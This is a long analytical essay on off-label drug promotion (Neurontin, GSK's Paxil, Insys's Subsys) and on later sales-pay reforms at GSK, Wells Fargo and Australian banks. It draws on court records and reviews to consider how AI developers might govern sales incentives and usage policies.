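Off-label promotion mostly takes place in private conversations, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who took part. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analysed 41 whistleblower complaints from US federal fraud cases that became public between 1996 and 2010. The whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for causing the government to pay improper claims and keep part of any money recovered. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were managers and five were doctors from outside the companies. The complaints belonged to 18 cases, 16 of which had settled for a total of $7.9 billion.

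| What the complaint alleged | Complaints, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Promotion for a different disease | 35 |
| Promotion for a variation on the approved use, such as a milder form or another age group | 22 |
| Promotion of an unapproved dose | 14 |
| Gifts, fees or other financial incentives for doctors | 35 |
| False or one-sided accounts of the evidence | 31 |
| Efforts to conceal the promotion | 25 |
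| Pay or other incentives that rewarded staff for off-label sales | 15 |

One whistleblower complaint concerned Orphan Medical, which sold Xyrem, the drug in *Caronia*. The whistleblower said Xyrem's approved market was so small that salespeople could meet their quotas only by selling it for unapproved uses. Another complaint described a sales contest that rewarded compliance with an off-label marketing programme, and a third described payments to employees for keeping quiet.

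Pay probably rewarded off-label sales more often than the 15 complaints in 41 suggest. The whistleblowers' lawyers had to show that a company caused false claims, which they could do without describing its pay plan.

Sixteen complaints described warnings from company lawyers against off-label promotion. Employees generally saw these warnings as a way for the company to deny responsibility later, since their managers told them something else in person. One whistleblower said the company put "do not detail" labels, meaning "do not use in sales visits", on off-label material and designed them to peel off easily. Twelve complaints mentioned direct orders to conceal off-label marketing, such as by removing references to it from internal reports. A compliance department would have found nothing wrong at these companies by counting warnings and training sessions.

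The complaints give only the accusers' side. None of the allegations had been tested at a full trial, and some may be false. The whistleblowers also stood to gain money, and the man who reported Neurontin received about $24.64 million. Pfizer alone accounted for eight of the 41 complaints, so a few companies' practices may weigh heavily in the totals. However, the Justice Department had investigated every case in the sample and chosen to join it, so the study is good evidence of the methods companies used. Because it includes only accused companies, it can't show how common those methods were in the industry or whether companies that paid their staff differently behaved better.

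Off-label promotion comes to light largely through those who gain by reporting it. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined 74 British cases from 2003 to 2012 that were decided by the drug industry's own regulator. Rival companies started 57% of them and health professionals 22%. Company representatives and employees started only three, and the regulator's active monitoring led to one.

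### Neurontin: a quota beyond the approved market

Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, launched Neurontin in February 1994. The FDA had approved it only for adults with epilepsy to take alongside another drug. Sales for this use soon levelled off. Warner-Lambert was then spending heavily on two other medicines that had not yet earned anything, and it expected Neurontin's patent to expire in 1998.

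Parke-Davis could have asked the FDA to approve more uses. In May 1995 it forecast that yearly sales for bipolar disorder would peak at $36 million without approval and exceed $80 million with it. The company chose not to seek approval because that would have let makers of cheap generic copies sell them for the same uses and compete with pregabalin, a chemically similar drug it was developing. Prosecutors accepted that the company was free to make this choice, but it was a crime to promote the unapproved uses anyway.

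Senior management set the strategy and used quotas to impose it on the sales force. A former sales representative described targets for increasing Neurontin prescriptions in each territory. Anyone who missed them went on a three-month improvement plan, then faced probation and dismissal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this approach succeeded in getting the sales force to promote unapproved uses. The threat was much the same as at Wells Fargo, and commission plays no part in the prosecutors' account of it.

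The choice of doctors is some of the plainest evidence. Sales representatives called on pain specialists, who had no approved use for the drug. When the company flew doctors to a resort in Hawaii in 2000, it invited anaesthetists and deliberately left out epilepsy specialists. Anyone at headquarters who compared the call lists with the label would have seen the problem without listening to any sales visits.

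Sales representatives were not supposed to raise off-label uses, so they learned to prompt doctors to ask about them. A representative might remark that over half of Neurontin patients did not have epilepsy, and almost any reply would lead to the subject. A data supplier found that an unapproved use was the main message in 30–50% of sales visits. Some claims were false. In August 1998, for example, a representative told a New Jersey doctor that the FDA had approved Neurontin for chronic pain. The company also promoted Neurontin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, and continued after the FDA rejected that use in 1997.

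Parke-Davis also employed "medical liaisons", whom doctors took for neutral scientific experts. David Franklin, the liaison who became the whistleblower, had a doctorate in biochemistry and no clinical experience, but the company told him to present himself as a neurology specialist. Former employees said they had learned that the body excreted any amount above 3,600 milligrams a day, with no further benefit. Higher doses meant more sales, so the company told liaisons not to mention this.

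Off-label uses grew from about 15% of all Neurontin use in 1994 to 94% in 2002. The company did not cause all of this growth. Prosecutors estimated that about 26% of sales would have been off-label without improper promotion, and two sound studies of nerve pain appeared in 1997. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs' spending on Neurontin rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002, and attributes part of the increase to illegal marketing.

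The number of patients harmed is unknown. Prosecutors decided that assessing thousands of individual claims would delay sentencing too much. In one case, a company representative paid to accompany a doctor through the day's appointments and saw a 65-year-old veteran who was taking Neurontin for pain and had developed blurred vision. The representative assured the doctor that such side effects were mild and temporary, and the patient stayed on the drug. The representative then boasted about it in a voicemail, which a regional business director forwarded to the whole region as an example to follow.

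Two controls might have stopped this. The medical department was meant to supervise the liaisons, but they worked with the regional sales managers and headquarters gave them little attention. Senior marketing staff received a memorandum in October 1995 that noted how many sales visits included off-label messages. Prosecutors found no evidence that managers tried to stop the practice, or that the company disciplined anyone for off-label promotion before the government began to investigate. After the FDA's rejection, the company removed the word "monotherapy" (use as the sole treatment) from the titles of talks but continued to hold them.

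### GSK: territory sales goals

In July 2012 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty to three criminal charges in the United States and settled many civil claims, for a total of $3 billion. It was then the largest health care fraud settlement in US history. About $1.8 billion was for off-label promotion and payments to doctors, judging by the amounts listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The rest concerned prices and, for the diabetes drug Avandia, missing data and misleading claims.

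GSK paid its US sales representatives based on sales goals for each territory, which the Justice Department called "one of the driving forces behind much of the conduct". This is the most direct official statement in the three cases that sales pay contributed to the harm. But it is one sentence in a press release, without figures for what the staff earned or how the promotion varied with their pay. GSK later stopped using such goals to set the representatives' pay.

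GSK promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children from 1998 to 2003, although the FDA had never approved it for anyone under 18. The company helped publish a journal article reporting that the drug worked in young patients, when the trial had failed to show this, and it did not release data from two other trials that had also failed. Since 2004 Paxil's label, like those of other antidepressants, has warned of an increased risk of suicidal thinking in young patients, so children took on this risk for a benefit that GSK's own trials had not found. GSK also promoted another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, for weight loss and sexual problems, and paid for doctors to attend meetings at lavish resorts.

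Apart from the charges in the guilty plea, these remain allegations that GSK settled. The government's account does not describe what GSK's compliance staff did during the five years of promotion. Four whistleblower lawsuits prompted the off-label part of the civil settlement, which suggests that internal reporting was not enough. If a company gives its salespeople distorted evidence, such as the misleading article, they can also deceive doctors without knowing it.

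### Insys: bonuses that rose with the dose

Insys Therapeutics sold Subsys, a spray containing the powerful opioid fentanyl. In 2012 the FDA approved it only for sudden spikes of severe pain in cancer patients, and the label required the first dose to always be 100 micrograms. Doctors, pharmacists and patients all had to sign a form confirming that they understood the risk of addiction and overdose. *United States v. Simon* (Selya, 2021), the appeals court's ruling on five of the company's executives, describes what happened next.

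Most patients who started on Subsys did not renew their prescriptions after the first month. Insys's founder, John Kapoor, blamed low starting doses. The company then revised its pay plan so that salespeople earned a higher percentage of the price on stronger doses, which also cost more. In an invented example, a salesperson might earn 5% on a $1,000 prescription, or $50, and 8% on a $4,000 one, or $320, so a fourfold increase in price would raise the bonus more than sixfold.

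Whenever a doctor prescribed one of the two lowest doses, Insys alerted the salesperson, who had 24 hours to report why and how the doctor planned to increase the dose. Insys also gave its sales force a ranking of doctors by how much fentanyl and other opioids they already prescribed. Most of the doctors listed were pain specialists, although cancer specialists were more likely to have patients for whom the FDA had approved the drug.

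Insys also paid doctors $1,000 to $3,000 an event to speak at programmes where they were supposed to teach their colleagues about Subsys. The head of marketing, Matthew Napoletano, wanted to judge these events by their effect on the audience, but Kapoor wanted to use how much the speaker prescribed. After a heated argument, Napoletano gave in and began preparing reports on each speaker's return on investment. Speakers who did not bring in at least twice their fees received no more events. The audience was often a friend or relative of the speaker. At one point, speakers accounted for 60% of the company's net revenue.

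Insurers were the last check on Subsys prescriptions because they had to authorise each one before paying for it. They generally required a cancer diagnosis and proof that other drugs had failed. When an outside firm handled the requests, insurers approved only 30–35%. Insys then took over the work, and the approval rate rose to 65–70% in a pilot. Its staff pretended to be calling from the doctor's office, reported past cancers as current and falsely claimed that patients had difficulty swallowing. They earned bonuses for meeting weekly approval targets. The insurers' check, a sales gate, failed because it relied on information supplied by the seller.

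The company's compliance checks had the same weakness. Sales representatives sent an outside compliance firm attendance sheets for the speaker events that often included the names and signatures of people who had not attended. They continued to submit false sheets after Kapoor replaced the firm with an in-house compliance officer. An outside consultant did find serious problems, including events with no safety content, according to FDAnews' *McCaskill Slams Insys’ Use of Speakers and Compensation Programs* (2018), which summarised a report from Senator Claire McCaskill's office.

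Sarah Fuller, a New Jersey woman who had sought treatment for back pain and other conditions, died in March 2016, and her family sued Insys. According to Business Standard, an earlier McCaskill report described a recording in which an Insys employee posed as a member of the doctor's staff and said Fuller's prescription was for cancer pain. Insys disputed some of the report's characterisations, and its chief executive blamed former employees.

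After a 51-day trial, a jury convicted Kapoor and four other executives of a racketeering conspiracy. Kapoor received five and a half years in prison, and the others received between just over a year and 33 months. In August 2021, the appeals court upheld the verdicts in full, including the jury's findings that four of the five had conspired to distribute the drug unlawfully. Those findings required proof that they intended doctors to prescribe it without a legitimate medical purpose. Kapoor had wanted to keep paying one doctor after a sales representative described the doctor's clinic as "a very shady pill mill".

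Insys is the best proven of the three cases, because a jury heard the evidence, and its pay plan was the most clearly dangerous. But the company was also bribing doctors and deceiving insurers, so nobody can say how much of the harm the bonuses caused.

### Integrity agreements and Pfizer's second settlement

Drug companies that settle fraud cases usually sign a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services to avoid losing access to government health programmes, which are a large part of their market. The agreement typically requires the company to train staff, have an independent organisation review its marketing and report regularly to the government for a fixed period, which was five years for GSK. GSK's agreement also let the company recover bonuses from executives, including former ones, if they or their subordinates committed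 serious misconduct.

Pfizer is the best-known test of integrity agreements. It bought Warner-Lambert in June 2000, after most of the illegal Neurontin promotion, and was already under an integrity agreement when the Neurontin case ended in May 2004. It accepted an expanded agreement as part of that settlement, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the new arrangements would ensure that any future off-label marketing was "detected and corrected on a timely basis". In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle allegations of illegal marketing, which again included off-label promotion.

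A settlement can concern conduct from many years before, so the dates matter. Lyrica, one of the drugs in the complaints against Pfizer, is the brand name of pregabalin, the successor that Parke-Davis had wanted to protect. It was still awaiting approval when Pfizer accepted the expanded agreement, so salespeople could hardly have promoted it off-label before then. The Pfizer complaints that Kesselheim and colleagues cite date from 2005 to 2009, although some described older conduct. If the allegations are true, Pfizer was running another off-label campaign while under close official supervision, just after paying to settle a case over an earlier one.

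This suggests that an integrity agreement is not enough to stop misconduct, though Pfizer is only one company and might have behaved worse without one. There are two reasons to expect weak results from such agreements. Outside reviewers see training records and brochures, but most selling happens in conversation in doctors' offices. The ultimate penalty, exclusion from government programmes, is also hard to use against a company whose medicines millions of patients need. Published descriptions of Pfizer's 2004 agreement emphasise training, certification and audits. GSK's 2012 agreement required a change to sales pay, which suggests that officials had come to see pay as part of the problem.

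### Were the fines too small?

Warner-Lambert paid $430 million to settle the Neurontin case. The drug's 2003 sales were $2.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing*, so the settlement equalled about two months of sales. About 90% of prescriptions were for off-label uses, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Formally Pleads Guilty to Fraud in Whistleblower Lawsuit*. Neurontin brought in 6% of Pfizer's revenue, which implies total revenue of about $45 billion. Pfizer's $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 would have been about 5% of that.

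These comparisons make the fines look trivial, but sales are the wrong yardstick. Much of Neurontin's off-label use was lawful, and the penalty should be compared with the profit from the illegal part. The U.S. Department of Justice tried to calculate this for mid-1995 to early 1999:

new prescriptions × share due to illegal promotion × profit per prescription

Doctors wrote 5.54 million new prescriptions in that time. The agreed gain from illegal promotion was about $150 million. At a profit of $80 per prescription, this implies that illegal promotion caused roughly 1.9 million of them, about a third. The criminal fine was $240 million, 1.6 times the gain, and civil payments added $190 million.

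Warner-Lambert therefore paid $430 million, almost three times the $150 million prosecutors thought it had gained. A penalty of that size would deter a company that expected to be caught, but a company that thought the chance of being caught was below about 35% would still expect to profit. The estimate of the gain was probably too low, since it left out profits after early 1999 from doctors who had already got used to prescribing the drug. The payment also came nine years after the campaign began, when the company had a new owner.

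A fine on the company also has little effect on the person who decided to break the law. The managers who approved the Neurontin campaign could earn their bonuses and leave before the 2004 fine. A company can't serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf. But to imprison an executive, prosecutors must prove what that person intended, which took 51 days of trial in the Insys case.

### What takes the place of a label in AI

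No agency decides which uses a general-purpose AI model is safe and effective for, so a salesperson has no approved use to exceed. The developer's own documents have to serve as the label. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. A system card, published with many new models, describes the tests the developer ran and the weaknesses it found. A contract can add limits for one customer. A salesperson who promotes a use that conflicts with these documents is doing something close to off-label promotion.

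The drug cases suggest some inexpensive ways to detect pressure to sell AI systems for unsuitable uses. One is to compare a quota with the size of the market for suitable uses, which would have exposed the alleged problem at Orphan Medical. If a salesperson's territory contains 40 hospitals that could each safely spend $50,000 a year on AI help with paperwork, the suitable market is $2 million, and she could meet a $3 million quota only by finding riskier uses. Another is to check which customers the sales force is calling on, as someone at Parke-Davis could have done. Usage-based commissions should also raise suspicion, as Insys's bonuses should have, because both reward heavier use.

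A drug label lists the uses that the regulator has approved, and any other use is off-label, whereas an AI developer's usage policy mostly lists prohibited uses and allows the rest. A county that buys a model to rank emergency calls may therefore break no written rule, even though nobody has tested the model for that job. To make its documents work like a label, a developer would have to name the high-stakes uses it had tested and require a review of any others.

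The developer also writes these documents itself. Parke-Davis could ignore Neurontin's label but could not change it without the FDA's approval. An AI developer that loses sales because of its policy can relax the policy or grant one large customer an exception, and the sale then complies with the rules. Sales pressure may therefore do more harm by weakening the developer's rules than by leading salespeople to break them.

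Drug companies also sell through doctors, who have medical training and a duty to the patient. The Insys case showed that money can corrupt this safeguard, but most AI customers have no equivalent. An executive who buys a system to assess benefit claims does not have to know anything about AI and owes the claimants no comparable professional duty.

An AI developer can find out how its product is used more easily than a drug company can. Parke-Davis needed market data to learn what doctors were using Neurontin for, whereas a developer that keeps logs can examine what customers do with its model. It gives up much of this advantage when it agrees not to retain a customer's data.

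The drug cases mostly came to light because the government had paid for the prescriptions, which let insiders sue and keep a share of the money recovered. An AI salesperson who saw a colleague arrange a dangerous deal with a private company would usually have no such claim, no matter how much the system harmed other people.

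## GSK and the banks that stopped paying for individual sales

By the time GSK settled the Paxil case and others for $3 billion in 2012, it had stopped paying its American sales representatives for their individual sales. It kept this policy until 2019. Wells Fargo and Australia's retail banks later made similar changes after scandals of their own. These cases give some idea of what happens when a company weakens the link between salespeople's pay and their sales, though nobody seems to have counted unsuitable sales before and after the changes.

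### GSK's new bonus

In January 2011 GSK abolished individual sales goals for US staff who sold to doctors. From that July their bonuses depended on their selling competency, customers' evaluations and their business unit's performance, according to GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline Revamps Rep Pay* (2011). A representative still gained when her unit did well, but so many people worked in it that one doctor's prescriptions made almost no difference to her pay.

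The 2012 settlement turned this company policy into a legal duty. The *Corporate Integrity Agreement* that GSK signed with the health department's inspector general barred the company from rewarding or disciplining a representative for the volume of sales in her own territory. The same rule covered her direct manager. Given what happened at Wells Fargo, the ban on discipline seems at least as important as the ban on rewards.

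Besides its rules on pay, the agreement required GSK to review at least once a year which kinds of doctor its sales force called on, a check that could have exposed the promotion of Neurontin. Monitors also had to spend whole days with field staff and listen to their meetings with doctors. They had to do this on at least 50 days in the first reporting period and 25 in each later one, which is very few for a national sales force, and a representative will behave better with a monitor beside her. Still, these visits let someone other than the seller hear the conversation, which a review of files cannot do.

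In December 2013 GSK (2013) announced that it would drop individual targets in every country. It also planned to stop paying doctors to speak about its medicines or attend conferences. By April 2015 the pay programme, called Patient First, had reached 150 countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Glaxo weighs compensation changes for U.S. sales team* (2015).

### Falling sales and unhappy representatives

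By then the programme was in trouble in the United States, where GSK's sales were falling. A 2015 post by the blogger 1boringoldman, *GSK*, reprinted a report by the journalist Ed Silverman in which representatives blamed the new bonuses for giving them less reason to promote prescriptions. They may have been partly right, but Policy & Medicine's *GlaxoSmithKline Plans Adjustments To Its Sales Incentive Program* (2015) noted that Advair, GSK's asthma medicine, was also facing stronger competition. Sales might have fallen under any pay plan, and GSK had no comparable group of US representatives on the old plan.

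Silverman also reported that managers sometimes still stressed prescriptions. If so, some representatives remained under informal sales pressure, and the programme was not a clean test of selling without it.

The replacement measures caused complaints too. GSK had outside firms assess representatives' selling skill through written tests and simulated sales calls. After Jack Bailey took over the US business early in 2015, GSK removed the simulations from the bonus calculation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that representatives would receive their target bonus, in effect a fixed payment, for part of the year while a task force reviewed the plan.

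Most of the evidence that Patient First did any good comes from GSK. In 2013 the company said customer satisfaction in the US had improved significantly. AMR Industry Alliance's *GSK*, a case study on the company's sales incentives, reports that US health professionals ranked GSK first for trust in a 2016 survey, for the fourth year in a row. In Scrip's *What Did Changing Sales Rep Compensation Do For GSK?*, a sales director in France said the model had worked well for customers and the business after a "bumpy road".

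Doctors' trust is valuable, but they had also trusted Parke-Davis's medical liaisons. There seems to be no independent study of whether GSK's representatives promoted fewer unapproved uses or whether doctors prescribed differently. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of representatives' pay, since GSK was under official supervision for much of the period and stopped paying doctors to speak.

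### The partial return of sales targets

In May 2019 GSK brought back some individual sales targets, which Reuters' *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives* (2019) called a "cautious return" to performance bonuses. The company was moving into cancer drugs and other specialist medicines, and was competing with rivals for experienced representatives. GSK said it was still the only drug company to have changed its sales incentives so broadly, and that its competitors continued to use individual sales targets.

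Variable pay stayed at 25% of total pay, or a third of salary, and GSK kept a cap on it. But representatives for specialist medicines would now earn it on their own sales, with a higher maximum. Those selling vaccines and the medicines that family doctors prescribe would still have group targets, but in smaller groups. The new rules began in the US, Britain and Canada. GSK expected that they might eventually affect about half of its sales force worldwide, and that about a fifth would have individual targets.

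GSK added safeguards alongside the targets. Representatives had to renew an ethics training certificate twice a year, and the company promised to monitor sales data for signs of abuse and make spot checks. Anyone who broke the rules would lose at least their variable pay.

A 2014 settlement with US states required GSK to keep Patient First until at least March 2019, according to Delaware News (2014). GSK announced the change two months after that date. It did not give the end of the obligation as a reason, but the timing may be significant, because GSK would have had less reason to change the plan so soon if it had found it good for business.

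GSK's experience fits Heider and Inderst's model of banks, in which a company is at a disadvantage if it weakens its sales incentives while its rivals keep theirs. GSK restored individual targets for its most complex medicines because selling them required the best salespeople. This is a problem for AI developers because a complex product also gives salespeople more opportunity to mislead, and a county office choosing an AI system may lack the expertise that cancer specialists have when they buy medicines.

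### Wells Fargo after the quotas

In September 2016, Wells Fargo announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches in January 2017, then moved the date up to October 2016 (Wells Fargo, 2016). Its January 2017 pay plan rewarded customer service, customers' use of their accounts and growth in the number of customers who used Wells Fargo as their main bank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wells Fargo's new bonuses* and Fox Business' *Will This Strategic Decision Hurt Wells Fargo Over the Long Run?* reported that branch results counted for more than individual ones.

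Rewarding bankers for account use is better than rewarding them for opening accounts, because a banker should earn nothing from an account she opens in secret and the customer never uses. However, Wells Fargo's staff had already learned to fake use by moving $100 in and out of an account. The plan also kept a reward for growth. The bank promised closer monitoring and regular reviews for unintended effects.

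American Banker's *Wells Fargo's new sales goals reward group performance* pointed out that the bank had released no specific measures, so outsiders could not judge how much the new plan differed from the old quotas. There is also little public evidence of how the plan worked in later years.

Other American banks were slow to follow. Soon after the scandal, Banking Exchange's *New carrots for Wells sales* described a survey by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer in which 55% of banks measured sales volume for incentive pay and 47% measured cross-selling. Only 28% were revising their paperwork and procedures for sales.

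### The Sedgwick review in Australia

Australia tried to change how its whole retail banking industry paid sellers. In 2016 the banks' trade association asked Stephen Sedgwick, a former head of the country's public service commission, to review the industry's pay practices. Thirteen banks supplied data. The most extreme schemes were for employees who sold mortgages, who in isolated cases could earn up to six times their salary in variable pay.

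Sedgwick (2017), in *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Report*, found too little evidence of systematic harm to justify banning all pay linked to products. But he thought some practices carried an unacceptable risk, above all rewarding staff for every sale beyond a threshold. This could lead staff to conclude that only sales mattered, even if they also had to meet a minimum standard of behaviour to receive the reward.

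Sedgwick made 21 recommendations. He said banks should stop linking variable pay directly to sales or sales targets, and base it on an overall assessment of the employee's work. Financial measures could make up at most half of a scorecard at first, and a third by 2020. Banks were also to remove accelerators and any other device with the same effect. He wanted executives' pay to follow similar principles, and asked banks to reconsider leaderboards, which show staff who has sold the most.

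Several banks told Sedgwick that they used scorecards, but they actually paid a separate amount for each measure. Under such a plan, an employee can neglect customer service, lose a small payment and still collect the large one for sales. Assessing the employee's performance as a whole prevents this. At Lloyds, advisers knew exactly how much they would earn from the last sale they needed to meet their quota. Sedgwick favoured letting managers use their judgment, because staff who do not know exactly what will trigger a bonus have less reason to rush a sale through at the end of the quarter.

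Banks worried that the first to reform would lose staff and business to the rest. But even discussing pay with one another could have broken competition law, so Sedgwick advised each bank to go ahead alone. To reassure them, he cited a survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which British banks reported no noticeable damage to their business from removing sales from performance assessments. The survey relied on the banks' own accounts of recent reforms, and Sedgwick acknowledged that their financial effects were hard to separate from those of other changes.

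### Compliance on paper and pressure in the branches

A public inquiry into misconduct in Australian finance told banks to adopt Sedgwick's recommendations "in letter and spirit", which made them harder to ignore. Four years after his first report, Sedgwick (2021) found in *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Final Report* that nearly all the banks' policies complied. Direct links between pay and sales were now rare. Most banks capped variable pay at 40% of salary or less, and some had abolished it for tellers. One large bank still offered more than 50% to a small proportion of its home lenders, but had agreed to reduce this.

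Almost all the banks said they had stopped using formal leaderboards, but employees told the review that some form of sales ranking survived, according to Banking Day. Most staff thought their bank cared more about customers than about sales, though a significant minority viewed their bank less favourably. Sedgwick warned banks not to talk about productivity in a way that staff would see as a "sales culture in disguise".

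A survey like this is an inexpensive way to find pressure that isn't written into any pay policy. Hong Kong's banking regulator, HKMA (2022), sent one to all front-line staff of the participating banks when it reviewed incentives. An AI developer could ask its salespeople every year whether they know their sales rank and what they think would happen if they turned down a large deal.

Sedgwick concluded that the risk of mis-selling had fallen substantially. This is plausible, but he inferred it from changes in pay and culture. Banking Day reported that the banks had made limited progress in collecting data on what happened to customers, and mostly relied on asking them whether they would recommend the bank.

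The reform also left out mortgage brokers, the independent sellers who arrange loans from many banks. Sedgwick had wanted to end commission based on the size of the loan, but the government favoured keeping commission and instead required brokers to act in the customer's interest. Banks that wanted good home-loan staff therefore had to compete with brokers' earnings. AI developers that sell through resellers could face the same problem if they reform only their own employees' pay.

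### Weakening the reward for a sale

The simplest design is to pay no commission. This removes a salesperson's direct financial reason to push through a doubtful deal, and the thresholds that make one December contract worth far more to them than another. Managers can undo much of the benefit by using sales to decide whom to promote or dismiss, which is why GSK's agreement banned discipline based on sales as well as rewards. The best evidence for dropping volume-based pay comes from the American bank whose loan officers made more bad loans when it moved them from salaries to volume-based pay. GSK's experience is better evidence of the drawbacks, such as complaints and difficulty recruiting, than of the benefits.

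Team targets still reward selling, but they reduce the seller's share of each sale. Suppose ten salespeople pool their commissions and divide them equally, so that a contract that used to earn the seller $10,000 now earns her $1,000. The earlier calculation assumed an expected penalty of $10,000 for an unsuitable sale. With the full commission, she would have made the sale however much she doubted that the product suited the customer, but now she needs to be 90% sure that it does. Her reward for finding a good customer has shrunk just as much, however, and GSK moved to smaller groups in 2019 partly to encourage what it called "individual discretionary effort".

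Sedgwick accepted bonuses that depended on the results of a bank or large unit, provided that an employee could reasonably believe her own sales were very unlikely to affect them. Bonuses based on a small team's results fail that test. The team's manager can also set each member a private quota, and colleagues may pressure anyone who turns down business. They may also keep quiet about each other's bad deals, since reporting one would cost the whole team money. GSK and Wells Fargo adopted team measures, but neither seems to have published results that isolate their effect on conduct.

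A company can also cap the part of pay that depends on sales. In 2021 Sedgwick asked banks to keep variable pay below half of salary and to ensure that sales explained less than a third of the differences in variable pay between people in the same role. As a rough illustration, the software salesperson with a $150,000 salary could then earn less than $75,000 in variable pay, about $25,000 of it from sales. Her original plan paid $150,000 in commission for meeting the quota.

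Sedgwick looked at differences in what people actually received, because the official weight of a measure can be misleading. If a bonus depends equally on sales, complaints, training and file checks, sales have a weight of 25%. But if nearly everyone gets full marks on the other three, sales account for almost all the difference between people's bonuses. Banks can also disguise sales measures. Sedgwick found that some banks classed the number of products each customer held as a "customer" measure, although Wells Fargo had pursued the same number with such bad results. Under a fixed cap, a salesperson who reaches the limit in November may hold her next deal back until January.

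Australia's example shows that an industry will adopt limits like these under enough pressure. It is reasonable to guess from the lending studies that the limits reduce unsuitable sales, but nobody has shown this directly.

### Paying later, or taking pay back

Deferral means paying part of a commission months or years after the sale, and only if no problem has appeared. It should make a salesperson care about what happens after the contract is signed. It also makes penalties easier to impose, as Wells Fargo's board found when it cancelled shares that its executives had not yet received.

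Deferral alone may achieve little. Suppose a company holds back half of a $10,000 commission for two years and has a 20% chance of discovering an unsuitable sale in that time. A salesperson who makes such a sale has an expected loss of only $1,000. She can also spend the two years keeping the customer from complaining, or move to a competitor that compensates her for the money she leaves behind. In the loan-officer experiments, delaying payment also weakened the effect of rewarding good loans. For AI systems, the delay might have to be long, because a benefits agency using one could wrongly refuse claims for years before anyone noticed.

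A clawback recovers money that the company has already paid, but it too is a weak deterrent if it takes back only the commission on the bad sale. A salesperson who earns $10,000 and has a 20% chance of having to return it will still keep $8,000 on average, so the sale remains profitable for them unless detection is certain. At that chance of detection, the total penalty has to exceed five times the commission before the salesperson loses money on average from an unsuitable sale. GSK's executives faced a penalty closer to that size. Under the company's agreement with the government, an executive involved in serious misconduct could lose up to three years of performance pay, including long-term awards.

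Few employers would take so much from an ordinary salesperson, who may have spent the money, and employment law may limit what an employer can recover. Companies are slow to use the power they have to claw back pay, as Wells Fargo's board was. A harsh clawback could also give salespeople and their managers a stronger reason to hide a bad sale.

Paying for good customer outcomes goes further than either, because the salesperson earns more when the product turns out well. The loan-officer experiments support this approach, which has the strongest evidence of any design discussed here.

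Finding an outcome to measure is difficult. Outside lending, most sellers use customer satisfaction, but staff can manipulate the scores, as some did at Wells Fargo, or just ask customers for high ones. In AI sales, a high score may even be a warning sign, since a customer who persuaded a developer to remove a safeguard will probably be very pleased. A better measure would come from someone outside the deal. If an agency uses a model to assess benefit claims, for instance, the developer could look at how often independent reviewers overturn the decisions. Salespeople might then avoid difficult but worthwhile customers, so the measure would need to account for the difficulty of each use.

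### Making the bonus depend on conduct

Some companies pay a bonus only to staff who meet a compliance condition. Sedgwick recommended this for Australian banks, and GSK included it in its 2019 plan. Staff who fail the condition lose the whole bonus, not just the commission on one sale, so it can deter misconduct that a small clawback would not.

A pass-or-fail condition on a bonus works only if bad selling can make someone fail, and the test at Lloyds was weak on this point. A company can also weaken the condition by basing it on training certificates, which show that a salesperson attended a course but are little evidence of how she treats customers. Sedgwick saw a drawback in the all-or-nothing design itself, because it leaves no room for degrees of good conduct. A manager may also hesitate to cancel a good seller's entire bonus over one lapse. Sedgwick advised banks to use such conditions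 sparingly and to count behaviour in the main assessment as well.

A narrower and cleverer rule in GSK's agreement required the company, where appropriate, to exclude from bonus calculations any sales that might indicate off-label promotion. This removes the reward without requiring anyone to prove that a representative did wrong. An AI developer could likewise withhold usage-based commission on any high-stakes use that no reviewer had approved. Salespeople would then have a reason to report a new use promptly instead of letting it pass as a rise in volume. They could still describe a risky use as harmless, so someone would have to check a sample of the descriptions against what customers were doing.

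### What US authorities asked for, and what remains

Soon after the Wells Fargo scandal broke, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance on "production incentives", or pay linked to sales and similar results. CFPB's *Compliance Bulletin 2016-03* (2017) says that reasonable incentives can benefit customers if firms monitor them properly, and it does not ask banks to abolish them. It gives examples of incentives that contributed to serious harm and describes steps that firms should take to manage the risk.

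The bureau withdrew the bulletin on 12 May 2025, as NCLC's *Bulletin 2016-03* (2017) records, along with dozens of other documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) quotes the bureau's notice as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but the bureau does not appear to have reissued this one. The laws against unfair and deceptive practices remain in force, so a bank can still get into legal trouble over sales that its pay plan encouraged, though it no longer has the bulletin's official description of how to avoid that.

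In March 2023 the Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme for companies settling criminal cases. The companies had to build compliance criteria into their pay systems, and could reduce their fines by a dollar for every dollar of pay they withheld from the people responsible for the wrongdoing. According to National Law Review, the programme also encouraged companies to recover pay from the wrongdoers' supervisors.

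When the U.S. Department of Justice published its *Corporate Enforcement Note* on the pilot, 16 companies had added compliance criteria to their pay, but only three had used the reduction. This suggests that changing a bonus plan is easier than taking money from specific people. The companies' compliance also doesn't show whether their employees behaved better afterwards.

It is unclear whether any of the pilot is still in force. Its three years ended in March 2026, and the department does not appear to have announced a renewal. On 10 March 2026 it adopted its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), this replaced earlier policies issued by individual parts of the department. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes wording that covers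 all of those parts' "corporate enforcement policies", and lawyers could dispute whether the pilot on pay was one.

Neither measure would have had much effect on how AI developers pay their salespeople. The bureau's bulletin was for financial firms, and the Justice Department's programme applied only once a company was close enough to a criminal conviction to need a settlement.

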